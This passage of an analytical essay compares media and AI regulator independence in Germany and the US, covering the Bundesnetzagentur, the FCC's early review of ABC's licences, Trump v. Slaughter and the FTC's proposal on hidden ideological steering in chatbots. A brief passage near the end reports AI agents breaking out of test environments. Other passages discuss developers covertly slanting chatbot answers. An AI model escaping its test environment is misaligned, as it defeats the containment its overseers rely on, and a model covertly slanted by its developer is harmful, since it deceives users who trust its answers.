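The authorities get most of their money from a share of just under 2% of the broadcasting fee, which costs each household about €18 a month. This keeps their funding out of the annual budget and makes them less dependent on the companies they supervise. A Land can still pass a law that gives its authority only part of this share. All 16 Länder must agree on the fee, and an independent commission advises them. In 2021 the Constitutional Court imposed an increase that Saxony-Anhalt had blocked, but the Länder failed to adopt the next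 increase in time for January 2025.

### Blocs, delays and missing groups

The most serious criticism of councils drawn from social groups concerns the circles of friends. Paulus thought that representatives of associations depend too much on politicians, whose help they need in other matters, to stand up to them. The court replied that once the state side holds only a third of the seats, the circles will no longer simply mirror party lines. This is plausible for votes that a party bloc used to win by itself. It is less convincing for members who follow a party by habit, because a rule against holding party office does not change their opinions.

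The choice of groups can also be disputed. Large associations get seats, while people who belong to none of them cannot send a representative. The Federal Constitutional Court admitted that such representation is always imperfect. It described the members as advocates for the general public, not for the groups that chose them, and required legislators to prevent the list of groups from becoming fixed. They may, for example, let associations apply for some seats in each parliamentary term. Legislators still draw up the list, so a majority can favour friendly associations without breaching the cap.

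Councils of part-time members who meet a few times a year can be slow, and 14 authorities have to coordinate, so the authorities' directors decide together on national channels. In December 2021 the Russian state channel RT DE started broadcasting without a German licence, and the directors' joint commission banned it within seven weeks. This decision on conduct could be quick because the commission only had to establish that RT DE had no licence, not judge its reporting.

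### A federal agency for AI

For AI, the federal parliament chose the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which regulates electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), in effect since 29 July 2026, makes the agency the authority for the EU's AI Act unless it names another. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) lists transparency duties and banned AI practices among the rules it enforces within its area.

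Media companies are an exception. When they use AI for journalism or advertising, the authorities chosen by the Länder remain responsible, so a private station that broadcasts an unlabelled AI presenter would answer to its media authority. This follows the court's 1961 ruling. A non-media company that makes the same kind of video would normally answer to the federal agency.

An advisory council of 16 members of the federal parliament and 16 representatives of Länder governments proposes the agency's president and two vice-presidents. The federal government can reject a proposal and ask for another within four weeks, and it makes the final decision, according to the Beirat bei der Bundesnetzagentur's *Beirat schlägt Dr. Daniela Brönstrup als Vizepräsidentin der Bundesnetzagentur vor* (2024). All 32 council members would count as part of the state under the ZDF test. The test does not apply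 to the agency, which does not supervise broadcasters, but the comparison shows how much more freedom politicians have in choosing its leaders.

So far they have used it with restraint. The president, Klaus Müller, is a Green who took office in March 2022, when his party was in government. In November 2026 the council proposed him for a second term, as *Klaus Müller soll Präsident der Bundesnetzagentur bleiben* (2026) reports. He is due to stay until 2032, although a coalition of CDU/CSU and Social Democrats now governs, according to taz's *Bundesnetzagentur* (2026). Politicians from both coalition partners supported him. Keeping an opposition politician in the post is good evidence of independence in practice, but the law did not require it, and Müller, like Ofcom's chair, could hope for a second term.

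Critics have also used Müller's party membership against the agency. In October 2024 the agency approved its first "trusted flagger". Platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from such organisations. The announcement referred to removing hate and fake news, much of which is legal, and critics accused a Green official of organising censorship. The agency then corrected the text to refer only to illegal content. Platforms, not the organisation, decide what to remove, and users can challenge their decisions. But the accusation was easy to make because a party politician headed the agency.

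### Independence, task by task

The agency falls under the economics ministry, and German ministries can normally instruct such agencies. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Germany had failed to give it the independence that EU law requires in energy regulation. For digital and AI matters, the protection of its independence varies by task.

| Task | Who decides | Protection in German law |
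|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | A coordinator inside the agency | Complete independence; no instructions on its substantive work |
| High-risk AI in policing, borders, courts and democratic processes | A chamber of the president and two vice-presidents | Complete independence; no instructions |
| Most other AI Act duties, including labelling outside the media | The agency | No such clause in the AI law |
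| AI that federal tax authorities use | The agency, with the finance ministry's consent | If they do not agree by the deadline, the ministry takes over |

The coordinator has a separate five-year term, renewable once. The agency's president proposes a candidate after an open competition, and the federal president makes the appointment, according to the official text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. Sixteen people from research, civil society and business associations advise the coordinator in meetings that are normally public. They resemble a media authority's assembly but have no vote on decisions. In expert evidence on the bill, Müller-Terpitz argued that "completely independent" in the EU law rules out ministerial supervision of any kind, including supervision of legality and of staff. The German clause bars only instructions on substance.

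The AI chamber may prove less independent than it looks on paper. Its staff answer only to its members while they work for it, and it reports to parliament every year. But its members are the three people who run the rest of the agency, and the government chooses them. Sombetzki (2026), in evidence to parliament, questioned this design and noted that the AI Act generally intends these sensitive uses to be supervised by data protection authorities, which are already independent. The chamber's members must be independent in their chamber work but may have to follow a ministry's instructions in their other work at the agency.

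The chamber's work includes AI systems designed to influence how people vote, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. It doesn't cover ordinary labelling rules, although a campaign deepfake can also affect an election. An agency under pressure could pursue the opposition's unlabelled videos and overlook the government's. Parliament could close this gap by extending the ban on giving the chamber instructions to all the agency's AI work. The AI Act already requires national authorities to be independent, so this would mostly write an existing duty explicitly into German law. The government's review of the new structure, due by the end of January 2028, would be a natural time to make the change.

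None of these bodies is responsible for judging whether a chatbot's political answers are balanced. If the federal parliament gave that task to the Bundesnetzagentur, the Länder could argue, as in 1961, that the federal government was taking over their field. They would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot resembles broadcasting. In 2014 the court justified strict rules by pointing to television's reach, speed and power to influence, and said that new technology had not made those rules obsolete. A chatbot that millions of voters consult has much of the same influence, but it answers each of them separately, and the court has not yet ruled whether that difference matters.

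## The United States: the FCC and ABC's licences

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, moving in the opposite direction from Germany's constitutional court. Its reasoning covers most federal regulators. Two months earlier, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered eight television stations owned by the ABC network to apply for new licences years ahead of schedule. The order came a day after President Donald Trump called on ABC to fire a comedian. Nothing in the commission's design had prevented the review, which a federal judge blocked in November.

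### Five seats and a vague standard

The president nominates the FCC's five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and the president picks one as chair. Their five-year terms end in different years, and no more than three may belong to one party. When every seat is full, the president's party usually has three votes and the other party two, so the minority can object publicly to a decision but cannot block it.

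Nobody has to fill the minority's seats, though. When ABC went to court in August 2026, two of the commission's five seats were vacant, according to ABC and Disney's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Brendan Carr, the chair, and Olivia Trusty are Republicans, and Anna Gomez is the only Democrat.

Commissioners also have no explicit statutory protection against removal without cause. The Communications Act of 1934 fixes their terms but lists no grounds for dismissal, so their job security has depended on custom, as much of Ofcom's independence does.

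The FCC licenses individual stations, not networks. A licence normally lasts eight years, according to a background note that the FCC published with a statement by Gomez, and renewals come up state by state. The commission must decide whether a station serves the "public interest", a phrase that Congress left largely undefined. FCC staff read it narrowly in January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, when they dismissed a complaint that ABC had favoured Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential debate. They wrote that the agency would not act as an "arbiter of truth in journalism". Carr reads the phrase broadly, as a mandate on viewpoints. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* reports that he has repeatedly argued that the FCC can punish stations for "news distortion" and perhaps take away their licences.

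The chair organises the commission's work, and its staff bureaus issue orders in its name. Carr could therefore open an inquiry into a broadcaster by instructing a bureau, without asking the other commissioners to vote.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. It has five seats and the same party limit as the FCC, but its members had stronger statutory protection against dismissal. They served seven-year terms, and the law let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of any of these failings, and told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

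Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the same agency and the same clause. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a conservative FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, who was obstructing his New Deal policies. The Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt because it regarded the FTC's work as mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and so outside the president's control.

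On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that case in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on Article II of the constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, and Roberts held that all of this is executive power, even though the 1935 court had classified it differently. He reasoned that because no president can do this work alone, officials do it on the president's behalf, and the president must be able to dismiss those he does not trust.

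The main argument is that voters cannot tell whom to blame for a bad decision if a commissioner answers to nobody they can remove. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Roberts added that an agency shielded from the president is still subject to politics, because it often becomes more obedient to Congress instead.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, gave a good example in a separate opinion. Humphrey was not a neutral expert. He got the job after a failed run for the Senate, apparently for his loyalty to the Republican party, and had close ties to timber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. Hungary and Poland strengthen this argument, because fixed terms there let a defeated party keep control of a regulator for years. An American president can avoid that problem without abolishing a commission, but this also means that every new president can take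 control of it immediately.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She wrote that the constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and that Congress and presidents of both parties had been creating protected commissions since 1887. She argued that some decisions should depend on judgment and expertise rather than on who is out of favour with those in office. She quoted the 1935 court's observation that someone who serves at another person's pleasure cannot be relied on to resist that person's will.

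The accountability argument is weakest for a regulator of news. It relies on voters to punish a president who misuses an agency, but a president who controls the broadcasting regulator can pressure the stations where many voters would learn of the misuse. Gorsuch partly shared this worry. He wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing", and used an FCC threat over late-night comedy as an example of what agencies now do. He suggested that a company out of favour might survive an FCC investigation, but would find it much harder to withstand several agencies acting together under the White House. His remedy is for courts to limit the powers Congress has handed to agencies.

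### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The majority did not apply its reasoning to one large regulator, the Federal Reserve. It said that the central bank may belong to a separate tradition that began with the first national banks, which presidents did not fully control.

On the same day, the court decided *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before her appointment. The court refused by five votes to four to let him remove her while the case continued. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the court ruled on the narrow ground that the law allows removal only for cause and Trump had not given Cook a chance to answer the accusation. But Roberts also wrote that the government's position would in effect turn this protection into employment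 at will.

The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. The majority's answer was historical, and the FCC, created in 1934, has no comparable history. But the practical case for independence from politicians is at least as strong for broadcasting, because politicians may want low interest rates before an election, and they always want friendly news coverage.

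Congress could still make it harder for one party to control an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests minimum attendance rules and supermajority votes, which would require the consent of a member from the minority party. A supermajority rule would achieve little on its own, because a president could dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty. Requiring at least four commissioners to attend would prevent that, but it would also let either side shut the agency down, as happened in South Korea and Taiwan. The president could veto either change.

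The ABC dispute started long before the ruling in *Slaughter*, so the ruling did not cause it. Trump could choose an FCC chair who shared his view of ABC without dismissing anyone.

### From a debate to a joke

Trump had talked about taking away ABC's licences since at least 2020. He did so more often after the network hosted the debate with Harris in September 2024, where the moderators corrected some of his statements. In January 2025 Carr became chair and within days reopened the complaint about the debate, along with complaints against stations owned by CBS and NBC. The staff who had rejected those complaints had also rejected a petition against a Fox station in Philadelphia over Fox News's coverage of a voting machine company, but Carr did not reopen it. ABC and Disney present the contrast as evidence of bias, and it is hard to explain otherwise, although the petition against Fox challenged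 a licence renewal and was not an ordinary complaint.

In March 2025 Carr ordered a second inquiry, into whether the diversity policies of Disney, which owns ABC, discriminated in employment. FCC rules do ban stations from discriminating.

The most direct threat came that September, after the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said in an interview that broadcasters could deal with Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way", and that the FCC would have more work to do if they did not act. ABC took the show off the air that day and brought it back the following week. Because the pressure was informal, ABC had no FCC decision to challenge.

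In April 2026 Kimmel joked about the president and the first lady, and on 27 April Trump told ABC to fire him. Bloomberg's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026) reports that the next day the FCC's Media Bureau issued a two-page order telling all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal by 28 May. The stations include those in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Their licences were due to expire between December 2028 and August 2031, and six of the eight were less than halfway through their terms. The FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than half a century, and had never demanded one from all of a network's own stations at once.

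### The stated reason

The FCC said it needed the applications for its inquiry into Disney's diversity policies. The government repeated this in court, arguing that the FCC had issued the order because it needed more information (Jacobson, 2026, *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit*).

The inquiry was real and began more than a year before the joke, which counts in the FCC's favour. But it doesn't explain why the commission needed to put eight licences at risk on 28 April, the same month ABC finished answering a second long set of questions. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, made a similar point in its comments to the FCC. If the commission had evidence that ABC's hiring broke the rules, it could bring an ordinary enforcement case.

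ABC also argued that the process could only hurt it. According to its complaint, the law does not let the FCC grant a renewal so far in advance, so the commission could reject the applications or leave them pending, but not approve them.

The stations filed on time and under protest. TV Tech's *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as ‘Unconstitutional Retaliation’* quotes the New York station as calling the diversity inquiry a pretext "to punish the Station for speech the government does not like". The review was officially about hiring, but the FCC was also preparing to judge content. On the day of the filings, it published a notice claiming wide powers over programmes under the public interest standard, including the power to act against news distortion.

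In July, ABC and NBC decided not to broadcast a presidential address live. Trump said during the address that they should lose their licences for this, and Carr then confirmed that the FCC would consider ABC's decision in its review of the eight stations. Carr had already told the Financial Times, "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should."

TechFreedom proposed a better procedure, in which the FCC would say what the public interest standard requires, propose specific rules, and let those affected challenge them in court before it applied them to anyone. Broadcasters would then know the rules in advance. A partisan commission could still write partisan rules, but it would have to apply them to Fox as well as to ABC.

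### The injunction

ABC and Disney sued on 18 August. The case went to Loren AliKhan, a federal district judge in Washington and a Biden appointee. Two days later she refused ABC's request for an urgent hearing, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Biden Judge Hands Round 1 to FCC Chairman Brendan Carr*.

Challenges to the FCC normally go to an appeals court after the commission has made its final decision. ABC argued that a retaliation claim was different because the process itself did the damage, whatever the FCC finally decided. AliKhan refused to dismiss the suit, and on 25 November she issued a preliminary injunction that stops the early review while the case continues (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*).

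The judge had to decide whether the FCC had probably acted because of ABC's speech, and whether its action was serious enough to deter an ordinary broadcaster from speaking. She relied heavily on timing to decide the first question. She wrote that it was "no coincidence" that the FCC started the review the day after Trump criticised Kimmel's sketch, and that "Chairman Carr has taken President Trump's rhetoric as his marching orders", according to Commander (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*. She also found that the possible loss of a licence was an "existential" penalty and enough to chill speech, as Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026) reports. She called the case "not a close" one, and said the FCC may enforce the law as it sees fit but may not use enforcement to punish speech it dislikes.

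ABC also asked AliKhan to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" that would pressure it over its programmes. She refused because ABC had not said what future threats it might face, as Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. A call or an interview like the one in September 2025 would therefore not automatically break her order, though ABC could sue over it. The injunction also allows the diversity inquiry to continue.

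An FCC spokesperson called the injunction "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" and said the agency expected to win the case. News reports up to the end of November mention no appeal. The commission has not given up the theory behind the review. According to Coats (2026), when AliKhan ruled in *Gomez*, the commission was weeks away from a vote that relies on the same public interest standard.

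### What protected ABC

A judge whom neither Trump nor Carr could dismiss protected ABC under the constitution's guarantee of free speech. The FCC's five seats, fixed terms and party limit did not stop the review. The party limit did keep Gomez on the commission. In May she wrote to Disney's chief executive describing a "campaign of censorship and control", and ABC quoted her in its complaint. After *Slaughter*, Trump can probably dismiss her at will.

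Supporters of the FCC may see the ruling as partisan because of who appointed the judge, but she had earlier refused an urgent hearing and ABC's broader request. Some on the president's own side have also criticised the FCC. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called its conduct over Kimmel "dangerous as hell", and Gorsuch, whom Trump appointed, included it among his warnings. The evidence was also unusually strong. A higher court may still reverse the injunction, for instance if it decides that ABC should have waited for a final FCC decision.

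That strength came largely from Trump and Carr making their demands in posts, speeches and interviews, which gave the judge a dated record of each request and the response to it. A more careful chair could have waited three months, said nothing about Kimmel and cited only the diversity inquiry, which would have left ABC with far less evidence to show a court.

The network could also afford to sue because it belongs to one of the world's largest entertainment companies. Even so, it did not go to court until almost four months after the order. A small station owner facing the same demand might have dropped the programme instead.

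### What the proceedings cost

No station lost its licence, but the process burdened ABC before any decision went its way. By August 2026 it had answered more than 600 requests in the FCC's inquiries and handed over more than 13,000 pages. ABC says many of the requests concerned parts of Disney unrelated to broadcasting. Its stations had 30 days to prepare renewal applications that normally take months. Gomez has said of the complaint about the 2024 debate that "the process is the punishment". FCC staff had once dismissed that complaint, but it was still open.

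The effect on ABC's editorial freedom is harder to measure. ABC and Disney say that when the network declined to broadcast Trump's July address live, it weighed the risk of retaliation and streamed the speech online, which it ordinarily would not have done. The companies needed to prove that their speech had suffered, so the claim calls for some caution, but it is plausible and describes a specific programming choice that changed because of the review. Viewers had no way of knowing this at the time, and no one can count the reports or jokes that other stations dropped to avoid trouble.

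Almost seven months passed between the order and the injunction, including the campaign for the midterm elections on 3 November. ABC's stations kept broadcasting throughout, a much better result than in Hungary, where Klubrádió also won in court but only after more than four years off the air. Still, the FCC could have kept ABC under pressure until after the vote even if it lost every argument in the case.

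AI companies have no FCC licence to lose, but *Slaughter* put the FTC under the president's direct control two days before the agency proposed its rule on ideological steering in chatbots.

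## The United States: the FTC and chatbot bias

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat hidden political slant in a chatbot as consumer deception. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law and when it expects to act. President Trump had ordered the statement, and two commissioners approved it at a time when the commission had no Democratic members. By early December the FTC had not announced a final version.

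### A ranking of presidents

Missouri's attorney general, the Republican Andrew Bailey, had already tried something similar in July 2025. He wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test in which six chatbots had to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three put Trump last and one refused to answer. Bailey treated ranking Trump last as a wrong answer to a simple historical question. He suggested the companies might have broken consumer protection law and demanded internal records.

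A ranking like this is an opinion. Bailey would have had a deception case if a company had told its chatbot to put Trump last while advertising it as neutral, but he based his claim on the chatbots' answers and had no evidence of such an instruction. Letters like his can still put informal pressure on companies. A company that wants to avoid another one can tell its chatbot to refuse the question or rank Trump higher.

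### From federal purchasing to consumer law

Two weeks after Bailey's letters, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It bars federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026) and requires suppliers' models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

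The order drew on a real case from 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of historical figures with the wrong race or sex. Google apologised and temporarily stopped it from generating images of people. But the order also names ideas it objects to, including critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism. All of them are associated with the left, so its definition of neutrality is one-sided.

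In guidance issued on 11 December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts for large language models, obtain basic documents about each model, and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The order lets suppliers comply by disclosing the model's standing instructions, known as the system prompt.

Three digital rights groups that oppose the FTC's proposal accept that the government may generally choose what it buys (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026)). Still, a developer that sells one model to both agencies and the public might change the model's answers for everyone to keep a federal contract.

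On the day the budget office issued its guidance, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which covered the whole market rather than just government purchasing. It mainly targeted state regulation. Moriarty (2026) writes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that Congress had declined to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and that the Senate had rejected a ten-year ban on such enforcement by 99 votes to one. The order directed the justice department to challenge state laws in court and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.

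Trump gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require companies to alter "the truthful outputs of AI models". That instruction settled the main conclusion before the agency began its analysis. The FTC published its proposal almost four months after the March deadline. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that public comments would help it write a final policy to advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI (FTC, 2026).

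### The argument, step by step

The FTC relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the agency's 1983 test, a company deceives customers if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their decision. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that implied claims can be deceptive and that misleading a small share of customers can be enough.

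The FTC then argues that when AI companies market chatbots as tools for solving problems, they imply that the system aims for the best answer the technology allows, and that customers rely on it. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the FTC cites one developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, users accept answers without further checking.

Under this theory, a company breaks its implied promise if, without telling users, it steers the system towards goals they neither asked for nor expect. The company's motive does not matter.

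| What the company does | How the FTC would treat it |
|---|---|
| Adjusts factual answers to fit an ideology, without disclosure | Probably deceptive |
| Makes the chatbot avoid politically sensitive topics, without disclosure | Probably deceptive |
| Alters answers to comply with a state law, without disclosure | Probably deceptive |
| Makes honest errors because of technical limits | Not deceptive in itself |
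| Understates how often its system makes errors | Possibly deceptive |
| Blocks illegal content or prevents cyberattacks | No objection |

A company can avoid liability by disclosing its goals clearly. A sentence buried in the terms of service or a single notice that later advertising contradicts is not enough. The notice must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect.

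Moriarty, a lawyer who once advised the former FTC chair Lina Khan, points out that the legal theory concerns what companies claim about their chatbots, not what the chatbots write, so a company could sell an openly left-wing chatbot. This limits the FTC's power, but the agency finds a promise of neutrality in almost any advertisement that calls a chatbot useful. To show that a company broke the promise, the FTC would have to decide which goals are ideological. In a footnote, it concedes that the line "may be difficult to draw".

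### Colorado's law

Colorado was Trump's main example of a state that forces companies to distort answers. Its original AI law required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Since the December order, the state has replaced it with a law that, in Moriarty's account, judges AI systems by existing civil rights law.

The FTC still objects to the revised law. It argues that the law could make a developer liable when a customer uses its system in a discriminatory way, so the developer may alter the system's answers to protect itself. In the FTC's view, a developer that does this without telling users deceives them, and obeying state law is no excuse. It also says that a state law requiring a company to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with the federal ban on deception and so gives way to it. Lawyers call this implied preemption,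 because Congress never wrote that the FTC Act overrides state AI laws.

The last step is the weakest, because a company in Colorado could satisfy both laws by following the state's rules and telling its users that it does. Disclosure, the FTC's own remedy for deception, would therefore remove the conflict the FTC claims to have found. The FTC also names no state law that orders a company to mislead anyone, and a policy statement lacks the force of law, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue. Moriarty thinks Ferguson knew the argument was weak. As Virginia's solicitor general, Ferguson had called the broadest form of implied preemption, which the statement relies on, "an incoherent doctrine".

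*Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, by the NCLC, a consumer group that represents people on low incomes, disputes the premise that correcting discrimination makes a system less accurate. A hiring tool that undervalues good applicants from one group makes mistakes, so fixing it would make it more accurate. The FTC has a stronger case when a developer changes a correct fact because it is uncomfortable.

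### The case for acting

The best argument for the proposal is that users cannot detect a slant themselves. Newspaper readers usually know a paper's politics and can buy another, but chatbot users see a single answer and rarely check it. If the developer has quietly set the model to favour one party, millions of people may receive a distorted account from a tool they consider neutral.

Consumer law already deals with a similar problem. Since at least 2013, the FTC has told search engines to label results that advertisers paid for. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) oppose the proposal in *Comments of TechFreedom*, but they accept that a chatbot would deceive users if it recommended products because of a hidden financial interest. A hidden political interest can do more damage, so it is reasonable to ask why it should be treated more gently.

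Supporters also think chatbots are already slanted. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the policy in full. It claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had programmed their models to present progressive values as neutral truths, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. Researchers have measured political leanings in chatbots, though different methods give different results. The FTC's theory requires deliberate steering, which a measured leaning does not show.

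Disclosure is also a modest remedy, because it leaves each developer free to choose its model's values. If the FTC acted only against companies that advertised neutrality while secretly instructing their models to take sides, its policy would be strong and fairly narrow. It could prove such a case with the company's own documents, without ruling on who was right about immigration or taxes.

### Objections from left and right

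The proposal goes well beyond such cases, and most of the more than 300 comments criticised it. The first objection was that the FTC had not found any deception. Fentonmiller notes that the agency does not identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. Sayyed (2026), a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, argues that when the meaning of an implied claim is not obvious, the 1983 test requires outside evidence of how consumers understand it. The agency offered no survey or complaints as evidence.

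The finding that users rarely check answers shows that people trust chatbots, but not that they think developers have made no choices about politics. In the FTC's examples of marketing, xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic describes Claude as safe, accurate and secure. Customers who see both advertisements have some reason to expect the chatbots to behave differently.

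The free speech objection has support from judges whom the administration would find hard to dismiss as partisan. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the Supreme Court held that government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". TechFreedom's lawyers argue that the FTC cannot enforce promises of objectivity without judging what is objective. They also say that the FTC's authority covers commercial speech such as advertising, and that a chatbot's answer about history or politics is generally not commercial.

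Earlier Republican chairs of the FTC took the same view. In 2004 Timothy Muris declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because that would have required evaluating the news itself. His reasoning also applies to chatbots, even though the FTC could call them tools rather than news organisations, because people ask them many of the questions that they used to take to newspapers and encyclopedias. Encyclopedias have promised accuracy and impartiality for a century without the FTC checking their articles for bias.

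Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that developers have no neutral model to return to. A language model first learns patterns from huge amounts of text, and at that stage it is of little use for most tasks. Developers then train it further, partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and each of those judgments involves values. The FTC can ask whether a developer lied about its choices, but it cannot ask the developer to avoid making them.

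The FTC's choice of examples has deepened the distrust. Its proposal warns about developers who correct "historical injustices" or pursue "so-called 'equity'", but gives no comparable warning about a right-wing slant. CyberScoop counted more than half a dozen mentions of Anthropic in the footnotes, many as examples of ideological bias. Anthropic has clashed with the Trump administration. The proposal mentions Grok only to quote an advertisement, although Elon Musk has publicly admitted intervening when he disliked its answers, including on South African race relations. His interventions are the clearest known case of an owner steering a chatbot's politics, so omitting them is hard to reconcile with a neutral concern for accuracy.

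Some conservatives and libertarians are as worried as the digital rights groups. Researchers at the libertarian Cato Institute wrote that the FTC was judging models the same way as the medical claims of dietary supplements, and called the comparison absurd. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute doubted that the agency could prove deception, because most chatbots already carry notices about their answers. Leah Siskind, a former White House digital official, called part of the exercise "petty squabbles" over which model is more woke.

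Two members of the House of Representatives, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Michael Lawler, took a middle position. They agreed that companies must not falsify facts in the name of fairness, but asked the FTC to protect work that stops models from discriminating against users.

The most common fear across the political spectrum was that later administrations would use the same power. A Democratic president's FTC could find that a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines suppressed accuracy. Conservatives who trust Ferguson with this power would also have to trust all his successors, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* each new president can install them at once.

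### Two votes

The commission approved the proposal by two votes to none. Trump had nominated no Democrats to replace the two he dismissed in 2025. A minority commissioner could have published a dissent asking why Grok was absent. Moriarty adds that such a commissioner could also have defended Ferguson if the criticism was unfair.

Ferguson had earlier opposed a complaint about a chatbot made by Snap, the owner of Snapchat, and wrote that applying Section 5 in that case conflicted with free speech. Several states filed complaints accusing Snap of advertising an unsafe chatbot as safe for children. If the FTC's complaint resembled those, it rested on a clearer false claim than anything in the 2026 proposal. The complaint is secret, so nobody outside the commission can check whether it did, and no commissioner from the other party can say.

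In 2020 Republican lawmakers wanted the FTC to act against social media companies for "censorship", and Trump pressed its chairman, Joe Simons, to help. Simons, a Republican, answered that the agency's authority covered commercial speech, not "political content curation". Politico reported that Trump's aides were interviewing possible replacements, but Simons stayed until after Trump's first term ended. He still had the legal protection from dismissal that *Slaughter* has since removed. Ferguson may support the 2026 proposal out of conviction rather than because of presidential pressure, but a chairman who shared Simons's view could now be fired for saying so.

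The FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 7 July and took comments until 31 July. The comment period is to the FTC's credit, since agencies don't have to consult on a policy statement. In November Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige, a director at the FTC, as a commissioner (Appel 2026, *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*). So people from the agency that drafted the statement may well finish it, again without a Democrat.

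The FTC can influence companies without making a final decision. Spencer Fane's lawyers already advise clients to list their systems' goals and compare them with their marketing. A company that quietly changes its model as a precaution has no final decision to challenge in court.

The agency has other ways to put pressure on the same companies. In late September it opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluator METR after AI agents broke out of test environments, as Zweifel-Keegan describes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. The investigation reportedly concerns agents' safety and consumer data, not bias, and the incidents were serious enough to justify it. But a developer under investigation is less willing to fight the same agency over how its chatbot discusses politics.

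### What a company would have to disclose

Suppose a developer receives a letter like Bailey's and tells its chatbot to stop ranking politicians. If a user asks which recent president did the most to fight antisemitism, the chatbot lists what each one did and declines to choose. The FTC treats undisclosed avoidance of politically sensitive topics as steering, so trying to satisfy Missouri's attorney general could break federal law.

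The developer could solve this by showing a short notice whenever the chatbot declines: "This assistant does not rank politicians." That is a fact about the product that most users would understand. A similar line in the terms of service would not be enough.

A second, harder case is the developer's instruction to mention past discrimination in housing and lending when users ask why wealth differs between racial groups. The developer believes this makes the answer more accurate, but an FTC lawyer might see an attempt to correct "historical injustices". In the FTC's example of an adequate notice, the company tells users that the system puts certain objectives ahead of what they request and expect. The developer would then have to publish a description of its product that it considers false, or drop the instruction. A vaguer notice saying that answers comply with anti-discrimination law might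 not be enough, and Arnold & Porter's lawyers find the proposal unclear on this point.

The FTC's staff would make the first judgment, and the commissioners would vote on whether to bring a case, either in federal court or within the agency. The company could appeal to judges, who would interpret the law for themselves and are the only people in this process whom the president cannot dismiss. But it would reach them only if it refused to settle and could afford years of litigation, and in the meantime it would have to guess what counts as a sufficient notice.

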